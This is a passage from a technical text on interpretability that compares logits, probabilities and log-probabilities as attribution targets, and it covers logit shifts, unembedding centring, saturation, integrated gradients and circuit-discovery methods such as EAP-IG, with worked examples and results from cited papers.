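To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One version had a penalty that pulled its implicit density towards that of the real images, another had a penalty that pushed it away, and a third had a penalty on the size of the logit gradients. They generated images from each network by following the gradient of a class's logit, and used a separately trained classifier to predict each image's class.

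| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the saliency maps followed the same pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map rated least important with the image's average colour and measured how well the classifier still classified the images. Maps from the network pushed away from the data did worst, although that network classified images better than the one pulled towards the data. When they used all the maps to explain the ordinary network, maps from the networks in the second and fourth rows worked better than the ordinary network's own.

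If logit gradients mainly described how a network classifies, we wouldn't expect another network's gradients to describe it better than its own. The experiment therefore supports the idea that logit gradients also carry information about the images. It doesn't isolate the effect of the uniform shift, because the penalties also changed the networks' predictions, and it covers pixels in small classifiers, not internal features in language models. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training gives a network a reasonable density at all. They advise avoiding logit gradients, or using them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties.

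Other evidence confirms that logits contain much more than the predicted class. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from the logits of ImageNet classifiers, and it recovered colours, textures and backgrounds. A uniform shift is only one number per image, so most of this detail must lie in the differences between logits, which the probabilities preserve.

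Whether training controls the shift in a language model depends on how the loss acts on the unembedding. For one position in a text with correct next token $y$, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to $u_k$ is

$$(p_k - 1_{k=y})\,\frac{\gamma \odot x}{\rho}$$

where $1_{k=y}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Summed over all tokens, the bracket gives $1 - 1 = 0$. Gradient steps that raise some tokens' vectors therefore lower others by the same total, and the average unembedding vector $\bar u = \frac{1}{V}\sum_k u_k$ never moves. It stays wherever the random initialisation put it. Lerma and Lucas make the corresponding point about their altered VGG19: the loss has zero derivative with respect to $t$, so further training would not remove the alteration.

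This partly supports the reply. If the initial entries are independent with mean zero, averaging over 131,072 tokens makes the entries of $\bar u$ about 362 times smaller than those of a typical $u_k$. The shared component would therefore start tiny and remain so under plain gradient descent.

Language models rarely train under these conditions. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, so the steps for different tokens no longer cancel. At any position, almost every token in the vocabulary is a wrong answer, and Adam magnifies the small gradients these tokens receive, which can move their weights in a common direction. Some models also use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the matrix gets further gradients from the input side, which don't have to cancel either.

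**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and it does favour a particular shift. Adding $v$ to every row changes the sum of squared weights by

$$\sum_k \lVert u_k + v \rVert^2 - \sum_k \lVert u_k \rVert^2 = 2V\,\bar u \cdot v + V \lVert v \rVert^2$$

which is lowest at $v = -\bar u$. So among all the unembeddings that give the same predictions, the smallest has an average vector of zero, and for that one the raw and demeaned logits are identical. With plain gradient descent and weight decay on a separate unembedding matrix, $\bar u$ shrinks by a constant factor at every step and nothing in the loss restores it. With Adam or a shared matrix, weight decay has to compete with the other forces on $\bar u$, and the result can settle away from zero.

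A penalty on the softmax normaliser, $\alpha\,(\log \sum_j e^{z_j})^2$, can also fix the shift. Developers can add it to the loss to keep the logits in a range where low-precision arithmetic works well. A shift of $t$ adds $t$ to the log-sum, so the penalty depends on the shift. The penalty pushes the log-sum towards 0, which gives the logits a different zero point from weight decay. When the log-sum is 0, each raw logit equals the token's log-probability. In the basketball example, the logits would become −0.133, −2.133 and −6.133, and the average logit would be −4.133.

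Even a penalty that worked perfectly on the training text would not make raw-logit attributions match those for log-probability. The penalty constrains the value of the log-sum on those prompts, but attribution depends on how much each feature changes the log-sum. If two features are always active together, and one adds 5 to every logit while the other subtracts 5, their effects on the log-sum cancel and the penalty is unchanged. Their raw-logit attributions are still 5 and −5. This cannot happen if the average unembedding vector is zero, because then no feature can add the same nonzero amount to every logit.

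Measurements from a trained model suggest that the shared component is nonzero and changes during training. In *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open language model, and then trained it further on a mixture of its own logits and those of an earlier checkpoint. On 200 examples, the mean logit was 3.65 in the earlier checkpoint, 2.87 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.97 after the further training. The average probability of the top token barely changed during the further training, from 0.85 to 0.83.

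The fall of 1.90 was not a pure uniform shift, which would have lowered every logit by 1.90. The maximum logit rose from 48.75 to 60.50, and the minimum fell from −26.63 to −35.75. But because of the fall, comparing raw attributions before and after the further training would still mix changes in how the model picks a token with a change in the overall level of its logits.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning after three passes through the data. Their interpretation shows how raw logits can be misleading.

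| Average logit | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 35.88 | 36.10 | +0.22 |
| All other tokens | 2.09 | 0.90 | −1.19 |
| Gap | 33.79 | 35.20 | +1.41 |

They read this as suppression of wrong tokens, since the correct token's logit hardly moved while the average of the others fell by 56.9%. The gap did grow, but how much of the growth counts as suppression and how much as promotion depends on where zero is. Adding 1.19 to every logit of the second model changes none of its predictions, but it brings the other tokens' average back to 2.09 and makes the correct token's logit 1.41 higher than in the first model, so the same result looks like pure promotion. The percentage also depends on where zero is. With 10 added to every logit in both models, the fall would be 9.8%.

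These figures also partly support the reply. The average of 2.09 is only about 6% of the correct token's logit of 35.88, so the features' raw scores for that token would exceed their demeaned scores by little in total. This may be why Heimersheim and Nanda found that raw logits often work tolerably in practice. However, the two scores could still differ greatly for individual features, because large positive and negative shared contributions can cancel in the total. Stability also wouldn't make the shared part relevant to the prediction.

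### Centring the unembedding

The remedy is to choose the shift oneself. Compute the average unembedding vector $\bar u$, subtract it from every row, and do the same with the output biases if the model has any:

$$u_k \;\longrightarrow\; u_k - \bar u$$

This is the shared-vector construction with $v = -\bar u$, so it changes no probability. Afterwards, the logits on every prompt average zero across the vocabulary, and so do each feature's contributions. In the basketball example, C's row changes from 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 to 3, 3, −2, −2, −2, and U's row becomes all zeros. The raw logit of basketball falls from 12 to 4, while its demeaned logit stays at 4.

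Centring also undoes any tampering of this kind. If someone has added $v$ to every row, the average is $\bar u + v$, and

$$(u_k + v) - (\bar u + v) = u_k - \bar u$$

so the original and altered models end up with the same matrix. Subtracting the mean logit, as attribution graphs do, gives the same scores as centring. If the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in, one has to centre a separate copy for the output, because changing the input embeddings would change the predictions. For a model with a soft cap, one can leave the weights alone and subtract the mean from the capped logits.

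Centring subtracts $a_s\, \bar u \cdot (\gamma \odot d_s)/\rho$ from each feature's raw score. Comparing this amount with the raw score shows how much centring matters in a particular model. If the amount is relatively small for every top-ranked feature, uniform logit shifts had little effect on the raw ranking.

Subtracting any weighted average of the logits, not just the plain average, gives shift-invariance as long as the weights are fixed and sum to one. The weights could, for example, be based on how common each token is. Putting all the weight on one token turns every logit into its difference from that token's logit.

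## Saturation when the model is nearly certain

Probabilities and log-probabilities are unaffected by uniform shifts in the logits, but they saturate, meaning they barely change once the model is confident. A feature can then add a lot to the correct token's logit and still score close to zero, because there is hardly any probability left to gain.

### How fast each target moves

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, the target $y$ and a rival $r$, and let $m = z_y - z_r$ be the margin between their logits. The softmax then reduces to

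$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The sensitivities in the table are the first section's derivatives with respect to $z_y$, which are $1-p_y$ for the log-probability and $p_y(1-p_y)$ for the probability.

| Margin $m$ | Probability of $y$ | Sensitivity of log-probability | Sensitivity of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
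| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Log-probability flattens only near certainty. When $y$ is very unlikely, its log-probability is almost equal to $m$, so each extra unit of logit counts nearly in full. When $y$ is very likely, its log-probability is about $-e^{-m}$, and each extra unit of margin divides the remaining gain by 2.7. Probability flattens at both ends. Logits flatten at neither, since the raw logit and the logit difference have a sensitivity of 1 in every row. (The demeaned logit has a constant sensitivity of $1 - 1/V$, which is a half with two tokens and practically 1 in a real vocabulary.)

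The table also holds for larger vocabularies if $m$ stands for the log-odds of $y$, $\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$. This equals $z_y$ minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. In the basketball example it was about 1.95.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the flattening with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". When they patched the model layer by layer, the log-probability of the answer levelled off after layer 17. Around the same layer, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability, which then levelled off too. Log-probability flattens as the probability approaches 1, so their claim that it stops rising meaningfully once the correct answer is the top guess is a little too strong. In a large vocabulary, the top guess may have a probability of only 0.2, so its log-probability can still rise by 1.61.

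Only probability flattens at the low end. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can fail to detect components with a negative effect in certain settings. This would happen in the first row of the table, where a component that pushes the margin from −5 to −10 lowers the probability by less than 0.007 but the log-probability by 4.99.

Rounding can turn a tiny sensitivity into an exact zero. In bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a probability above 0.998 rounds to 1. The probability reaches this level when the margin is about 6.2. Software that computes $1-p_y$ from the rounded value will then give every feature a log-probability score of zero.

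### Two features that can each do the job

Suppose features A and B each add 5 to the logit of $y$, the rival's logit is 0, and nothing else contributes. The margin is 10 and the model is almost certain of $y$. (These numbers, like the others in this section's two-token examples, are invented.)

| Target | First-order score of each feature | Fall after removing one | Fall after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
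| Logit difference | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 0.00023 | 0.0067 | 0.693 |
| Probability | 0.00023 | 0.0066 | 0.500 |

With both features removed, the model gives two tokens equal probability, so together the features account for the whole prediction. But the log-probability gradient attributes almost nothing to either one. Ablating a single feature attributes about 30 times as much to it, which is still only 1% of the joint effect, because the other feature alone keeps the probability of $y$ at 0.993. Ablating features one at a time can therefore miss redundant causes, just as using gradients can.

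Heimersheim and Nanda describe this situation as an OR gate, in which either component is enough. Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and denoising does the reverse. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing because the other input is still intact, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Likewise, if both features here start at zero, restoring either one raises the log-probability by 0.686, or 99% of the total, so denoising identifies both A and B.

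Denoising fails when a result needs both components, which can happen at the low end of the probability curve. If the margin starts at −10 and A and B again add 5 each, restoring the first raises the probability from 0.00005 to 0.0067, and restoring the second raises it to 0.5. In log-probability, the two increases are 4.99 and 4.31, so both features are visible.

Real models also have backup heads, attention heads that take over a job when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup replaces about 70% of the lost logit. In the example, by contrast, B does the same thing whether or not A is present, and all the redundancy comes from the softmax. Switching to logit differences solves the problem in the example but not the one caused by backup heads, because disabling the original head changes the logit by only about 30% of what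 that head contributed.

If the target is instead the log-odds, a feature's first-order score is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which is the log-probability score divided by $1-p_y$. This score doesn't shrink as the model becomes certain, and unlike the logit difference, it doesn't require choosing a competing token. But dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so using log-odds wouldn't raise the rank of feature C in the basketball example, whose low gradient score came from the near-zero probability of the words it suppressed.

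Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used log-odds to study how Llama-2 avoids an answer that its instructions forbid. They ran the 7-billion-parameter chat model on pairs of prompts that asked the same question, one forbidding the correct answer and the other an irrelevant word. They split the final state into 1,057 components (the starting embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks). In the run that forbade the irrelevant word, they replaced one component at a time with its value from the other run and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer. They kept only facts that the model could answer, so many of these runs would start from high confidence. If a run starts at 99.99%, a component that divides the odds by 10 lowers the log-probability by 0.0009 but the log-odds by 2.3.

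They then replaced components cumulatively, in rank order, and found that replacing the top 35 suppressed the correct answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. Ranking components with a target that doesn't saturate, then removing them in groups, is one practical way to deal with redundancy among components. Testing every pair of the 1,057 would have taken 558,096 replacements.

### Integrated gradients

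One can also keep log-probability as the target and stop relying on its slope at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. They applied it to inputs such as pixels and word embeddings, but the formula works equally well for internal features. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ on the prompt and $a'_s$ at the baseline, its score for a target $T$ is

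$$\text{IG}_T(s) = (a_s - a'_s)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial a_s}\Big|_{a' + \alpha(a-a')}\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every feature is at its baseline value, and at $\alpha = 1$ every feature is at its real value.

For A and B, take zero activation as the baseline, so the logits start out equal. Along the path each feature contributes $5\alpha$, the margin is $10\alpha$, and the sensitivity of the log-probability is $1/(1+e^{10\alpha})$. Each feature's score is

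$$5\int_0^1 \frac{d\alpha}{1+e^{10\alpha}} = \frac{1}{2}\big(\log 0.99995 - \log 0.5\big) = 0.347$$

That is about 1,500 times the first-order score. The two scores add up to 0.693, which is exactly how much the log-probability rises from baseline to prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

$$\sum_s \text{IG}_T(s) = T(a) - T(a')$$

Integrated gradients sum to the change in the target between the baseline and the input. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any target that is differentiable almost everywhere. In a full model, the sum has to include everything that changes along the path, not just the features of interest. For a linear target such as the logit difference, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same score as first-order attribution and ablation.

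In practice one approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and saturation makes this less accurate because nearly all of the sensitivity in the example lies in roughly the first fifth of the path. Five equally spaced gradients, each taken at the end of its step, give A and B 0.140 each instead of 0.347. Twenty steps give 0.287 and a hundred give 0.334. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking completeness and adding steps if the sum is off. Taking each gradient at the middle of its step reduces the error without adding steps, and five steps then give 0.324.

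The baseline affects the answer far more than the number of steps does. Suppose A and B are attention heads, which can favour either token, and we compare three baselines for the same final margin of 10.

| Each head's contribution at baseline | Baseline margin | Each head's score, log-probability | Each head's score, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10 | 5.000 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 5 |
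| 2.5 | 5 | 0.0033 | 2.5 |

The logit-difference scores vary by a factor of 4, only because the heads changed by different amounts, while the log-probability scores vary by a factor of 1,500. Saturation returns if the model is already confident at the baseline, because the whole path then lies in the flat region.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has no signal and a near-zero model score, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding. They concede that the all-zero embedding isn't a valid input to a text model. A researcher can instead average the attributions over many baselines, but still has to choose which ones. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that completeness holds for this average, so the averaged attributions sum to the target's value on the prompt minus its mean value over the baselines.

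Completeness doesn't determine a unique method either. Removing A and then B gives 0.0067 to A and 0.686 to B, which is also complete but treats two identical features differently. Averaging over every order of removal, known as the Shapley value, gives them 0.347 each again. But if A supplied 8 of the margin and B supplied 2, integrated gradients would give them 0.554 and 0.139, in proportion to the logits, while the Shapley value would give 0.410 and 0.283. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. Their paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain axioms, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected sets of conditions that do determine it uniquely.

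Most of a path can also lie in the flat region, which can add noise to the scores. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using the logit of the labelled class as the target. In the Inception-v3 classifier, the logit completed 90% of its rise within the first 28% of the path on average. Pixel scores from the remaining 72% were about 2.5 times larger in overall size than those from the first part, but positive and negative scores mostly cancelled, so together they made up only a tenth of the total score. Scores from the first part alone also better identified pixels whose removal changed the output.

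Miglani and colleagues found saturation with a logit target, which the table above lists as never saturating. Both can be true because a logit has constant sensitivity to the final state, while the layers that compute that state from the input can have flat regions. Miglani and colleagues also point out that using the probability as the target might reduce the noise, since the factor $p_y(1-p_y)$ shrinks gradients where the model is already certain, but they only derived this effect and ran their main experiments on logits.

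### Saturation in circuit discovery

Researchers who look for circuits face the same problem on a larger scale. A circuit is a small set of attention heads, MLP blocks and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on some task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, so patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each connection's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt by the gradient on the clean prompt. If that gradient is near zero, an important connection can score near zero.

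Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. The problem is especially clear when the target is the KL divergence, which measures how far a patched model's output distribution is from the original. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing is patched. Its gradient on the clean prompt is therefore zero for every connection, even if the model is quite unsure of its answer, so plain EAP can't use this target, but EAP-IG can.

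Each circuit was tested by corrupting every connection outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the model kept all of its performance.

| Task | Target | EAP compared with EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet…") | Probability difference | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 connections |
| Category names ("diamonds, and other…") | Probability difference | Large gap, growing with circuit size |
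| Later years ("from the year 1741 to the year 17…") | Probability difference | EAP lower by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Countries from capitals | Logit difference | EAP lower by at least 0.2 |
| "John and Mary" sentences | Logit difference | Both levelled off at about 0.6 |
| Gendered pronouns | Logit difference | Both reached more than 0.8 |

The six tasks differ in too many other ways to show whether the gaps come from the output softmax or from flat regions deeper in the model. The two largest gaps are on tasks with a probability target, which fits the softmax explanation. But the later-years task also has a probability target, and its gap is smaller than that of the capitals task, which has a logit target. Hanna and colleagues attribute much of the failure on verb agreement to EAP finding many heads but missing the connections that feed them, including the vital one from the input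 embeddings to the first MLP block. The procedure then discarded those heads.

EAP-IG was better at identifying the top 50 or so connections, but its total error in estimating patching effects was not consistently lower, so greater overall accuracy doesn't explain its success. On the category task, EAP-IG with the KL target even found a more faithful circuit than selecting connections by their real patching effects did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have scored well because it left out heads that hurt performance. Redundancy between connections may also explain the result, since they measured the effect of patching one connection at a time.

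In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined the gradient along the path for one connection on the "John and Mary" task. It was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so those stretches contributed almost nothing to the average. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that uses the model's gradients to avoid flat regions. They compared the three methods on GPT-2 Small, keeping 2.5% of the connections.

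| Method | Faithfulness, "John and Mary" | Faithfulness, later years | Time, "John and Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The biggest improvement came on a task whose target is a logit difference. That target is computed before the output softmax, so the flatness there must come from earlier in the network.

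Attention heads are one likely place for saturation, because each head uses its own softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that when only one key changes (the vector that a position offers for matching), the attention weight follows the same S-shaped curve as $p_y$ in the two-token example. A head that already puts nearly all its weight on one position is therefore saturated, as in the last row of the table, whatever output target the researcher has chosen. On Pythia-12B, they found many important keys and queries that gradient estimates ranked far too low. They removed many of these misses by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each change and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This took less compute than two extra runs of the model.

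By 2026, saturation had become a standard reason for choosing EAP-IG. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), on why models overstate their confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on knowledge editing, both explain that a fully activated neuron can have a near-zero gradient even when it is critical to the output. The second paper adds that this often produces "broken" circuits missing key intermediate nodes.

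In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use neither the path nor the corrupted prompt. They collect gradients from many paraphrases of a task and look for directions the gradients share. One part of their score rescales each gradient to length one before comparing them, which should cancel any shrinkage that affects the whole gradient equally. Another part uses the gradients at their original size, so prompts on which the model is confident may still count for less in that part. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings matched or beat those of the EAP family.

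### Whether a near-zero score is an error

Most of this work treats the flat gradient as a fault to repair. Sundararajan and colleagues object on principle, because it makes gradient attribution violate their sensitivity axiom. The axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient attribution gives $x$ no credit for the rise, while integrated gradients give it a score of 1.

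But a derivative measures the effect of a small change, not the difference from a baseline, and the near-zero score correctly reflects that effect. If feature A is weakened by 10%, so that it adds 4.5 instead of 5, the first-order score predicts that the log-probability will fall by 0.000023, and it actually falls by 0.000029. Training depends on the same derivative, so a confident, correct prediction barely changes the weights.

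The mistake is to read the score as a measure of how much a feature contributed to the prediction. A and B took the model from even odds to near certainty, yet a score of 0.00023 barely distinguishes them from a feature that did nothing. The sensitivity axiom is a reasonable requirement for measuring contribution, but it doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about the effect of a small change in a feature.

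Within a single two-token prediction, saturation shrinks every first-order score by the same factor, so the scores keep their relative sizes. If A added 8 to the logit difference and B added 2, their scores would be 0.00036 and 0.00009, which is still a ratio of four to one. Saturation causes problems when a researcher applies a fixed threshold, compares scores from different prompts, or studies a prediction with several rival tokens of unequal strength.

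The opposite objection applies to logits, which keep crediting features after the probability has stopped changing. We can see this by adding a third feature that also contributes 5 and comparing the result with the earlier cases.

| Features supplying 5 each | Probability of $y$ | Each one's logit difference | Each one's integrated gradient, log-probability | Fall in log-probability after removing one |
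|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 5 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 5 | 0.347 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.9999997 | 5 | 0.231 | 0.000045 |

The third feature raises the probability by less than 0.00005 but gets the same logit-difference score of 5 as a feature that, on its own, raises it from 0.5 to 0.993. Integrated gradients of the log-probability divide a total that cannot exceed 0.693 in this example, so each new redundant feature lowers the others' scores. The logit-difference total has no such limit. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* notes that different models often have different logit scales, so a contribution of 5 may not mean the same thing in two models. Probabilities are easier to compare across models.

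Heimersheim and Nanda defend logits because they are closer to how a transformer works. A component can easily change the logit difference by some absolute amount, but raising a probability by 20 percentage points is harder because it depends on what all the other components add. According to them, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If the aim is to describe what each component wrote, it makes sense for the third feature to get the same score as the first two.

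The extra margin can also matter to the output when the sampling temperature changes. Many systems divide every logit by this temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, a model with a margin of 10 picks the rival about once in 22,000 tries, so the third feature only lowers a chance that was already negligible. At a temperature of 2, the same model picks the rival about once in 150 tries, and the third feature lowers that to about once in 1,800.

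## When probability and log-probability rank features differently

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither probability nor log-probability, and both saturate. For a single token on a single prompt, they usually rank features in the same order. The two rankings can differ when a researcher discards the signs of the scores, averages over several predictions, or averages along a path.

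### Why the orders agree for one token

A feature's first-order score for probability is $p_y$ times its score for log-probability. All features on the prompt share this positive factor, so their order, signs and relative sizes stay the same.

For ablation, write $p_{-s}$ for the target's probability after removing feature $s$. The two scores are

$$p_y - p_{-s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log p_y - \log p_{-s}$$

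The drops in probability and log-probability depend on the feature only through $p_{-s}$, the target's probability after the feature is removed. Both drops grow as $p_{-s}$ falls, so a feature ranks higher on both when removing it leaves the target less probable. This holds even when later layers recompute after the ablation, because both drops use only the final probability. It also holds for log-odds, which increase with probability.

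Ablation doesn't preserve the relative sizes, however. In the basketball example, removing D had 36% of the effect of removing C on the probability, but only 29% of its effect on the log-probability. A rule that kept every feature with at least 30% of the top score would therefore keep D when the target is the probability but drop it when the target is the log-probability.

### Ranking by absolute size

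Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5. Removing feature A lowers this to 0.1, and removing feature B raises it to 0.95. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the section's other worked examples.)

| Change after removal | A | B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.40 | +0.45 | B |
| Log-probability | −1.61 | +0.64 | A |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | +2.94 | B |

A ranks above B on every row when the attributions keep their signs, because A supports the target and B suppresses it. The order depends on the target when features are ranked by absolute value.

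The disagreement can only go one way. Let $q$ be the probability after removing the supporting feature and $r$ the probability after removing the suppressing one. The suppressor has the larger effect on probability if $p_y < (q+r)/2$, and the larger effect on log-probability if $p_y < \sqrt{qr}$. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so the targets disagree only when

$$\sqrt{qr} < p_y < \frac{q+r}{2}$$

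and the suppressor then comes first for probability and second for log-probability. In the example, the two bounds are 0.308 and 0.525.

Log-probability gives supporting features an advantage over suppressors here because it cannot rise above 0 but can fall without limit. When the target's probability starts at 0.5, removing a suppressor can raise its log-probability by at most 0.69, while removing a supporting feature can lower it by any amount. Any feature whose removal leaves the target's probability below 0.25 will therefore outrank every suppressor.

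This affects published rankings, since researchers often care about the size of an effect and not its direction. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their absolute effect on negative log-probability. They also tried other metrics in Pythia-12B, on sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and reported some evidence that their gradient estimates are not sensitive to the choice of metric. But they compared estimated ranks with true ranks separately for each metric, so the estimates could be accurate for every metric even if each one ranked different components highest.

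### Averaging over prompts

Now suppose the target has a probability of 0.01 on one prompt, where feature A adds 1 to its logit, and a probability of 0.9 on another, where feature B adds 2. Each feature is active only on its own prompt and affects only the target's logit.

| Mean over the two prompts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, log-probability | 0.495 | 0.100 |
| First-order, probability | 0.005 | 0.090 |
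| Ablation, log-probability | 0.497 | 0.247 |
| Ablation, probability | 0.003 | 0.175 |

A ranks first for log-probability and B for probability, even though all the scores are positive. The factor $p_y$ is the same for all features on one prompt but differs between prompts, so it can change the ranking when scores are averaged over prompts. Averaging first-order probability scores weights each prompt's log-probability scores by $p_y$. The prompt with $p_y = 0.9$ gets 90 times the weight of the prompt with $p_y = 0.01$.

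A feature's average score can even have opposite signs under the two measures. If a feature adds 1 to the target's logit on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second, its mean score is +0.445 for log-probability and −0.040 for probability, so it counts as helping the model produce the target only under log-probability. Kramár and colleagues found that positive and negative effects often cancel across prompts, so they average absolute values instead. This prevents cancellation, but the reversal in the table remains because it doesn't come from effects canceling.

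Ranking the features by signed score on each prompt and then averaging the ranks avoids the reversal, because both targets give the same average ranks. For first-order scores, dividing each prompt's scores by the sum of their absolute values also works, because it cancels $p_y$. Both methods discard how much the features mattered in total on each prompt.

### Averaging along a path

With integrated gradients, the factor $p_y$ varies along the path from the baseline to the prompt, so it stays inside the integral. The score for probability is

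$$\text{IG}_p(s) = (a_s - a'_s)\int_0^1 p_y(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial a_s}\Big|_{\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Leaving out $p_y(\alpha)$ gives the score for log-probability. The probability score therefore gives more weight to the parts of the path where the target is likely. This doesn't change the ranking if the features' relative effects stay constant along the path, as in the two-token examples of the previous section. It can change the ranking when one feature has most of its effect early in the path and another late.

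For example, take a target with logit 0, a strong rival with logit 6 and two weaker rivals with logit 3 each. Feature A lowers the strong rival's logit by 12, and feature B lowers each weaker rival's by 6. Both features are off at the baseline. As both features increase together along the path, the target's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.907 at the end.

At each point, A's integrand for log-probability is 12 times the strong rival's probability, and B's is 6 times the weaker rivals' combined probability. Multiplying each by $p_y(\alpha)$ gives the integrand for probability. In this example, the integrals have exact solutions.

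| Method | A, log-probability | B, log-probability | A, probability | B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, at the end of the path | 0.027 | 0.542 | 0.024 | 0.492 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.190 | 1.810 | 0.329 | 0.576 |
| Ablation | 5.906 | 3.621 | 0.905 | 0.883 |

The first-order scores rank B first for both probability and log-probability, and ablation ranks A first for both. Only integrated gradients rank the features differently, with A first for log-probability and B first for probability. A gets 91% of its log-probability score in the first half of the path, by suppressing a competing token that has nearly all the probability. The target token is still unlikely there, so these gains add little to A's probability score. B gets 86% of its probability score in the second half.

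Shapley values also average over different starting points, so they too can rank features differently for probability and log-probability. In this example, A ranks first for both, but its lead for probability is small (0.463 against 0.442).

### Frequencies and ratios

If a model samples at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, a token's probability is how often the model produces it. In the absolute-size example, removing A makes the target appear 40 fewer times in every 100 samples, and removing B makes it appear 45 more times. Changes in log-probability measure ratios. The target appears one-fifth as often after removing A and 1.9 times as often after removing B.

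Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what changes a typical output would probably care more about B's effect on 45 samples in 100. But if the target is a rare mistake, a feature that raises its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 matters. That feature adds 4.61 to the log-probability but less than 0.001 to the probability, so it would barely affect an average of probability scores over many prompts. Log-probability is also the negative of the pretraining loss, so a feature's log-probability score shows how much it reduces the loss on that token.

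### Scoring a whole response

The case for log-probability is stronger when the target is a whole response $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a prompt $x$. The model's probability of producing it is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Log-probability scores therefore add up over tokens. Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and removing a phrase from the prompt lowers them to 0.6 and 0.4. The log-probabilities fall by 0.405 and 0.223, and the log-probability of the response falls by their sum, 0.629. The token probabilities fall by 0.3 and 0.1, but the probability of the response falls by 0.21, from 0.45 to 0.24.

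As with a single token, the probability $P$ of the whole response and its logarithm rank features the same way to first order, because the derivative of $P$ is $P$ times the derivative of $\log P$. The sum of the token probabilities can rank them differently. We can see this by treating the two prompts from the averaging example as two positions in one response, with A acting where the token's probability is 0.01 and B where it is 0.9.

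| First-order target | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the response | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the response | 0.0089 | 0.0018 |
| Sum of the token probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.18 |

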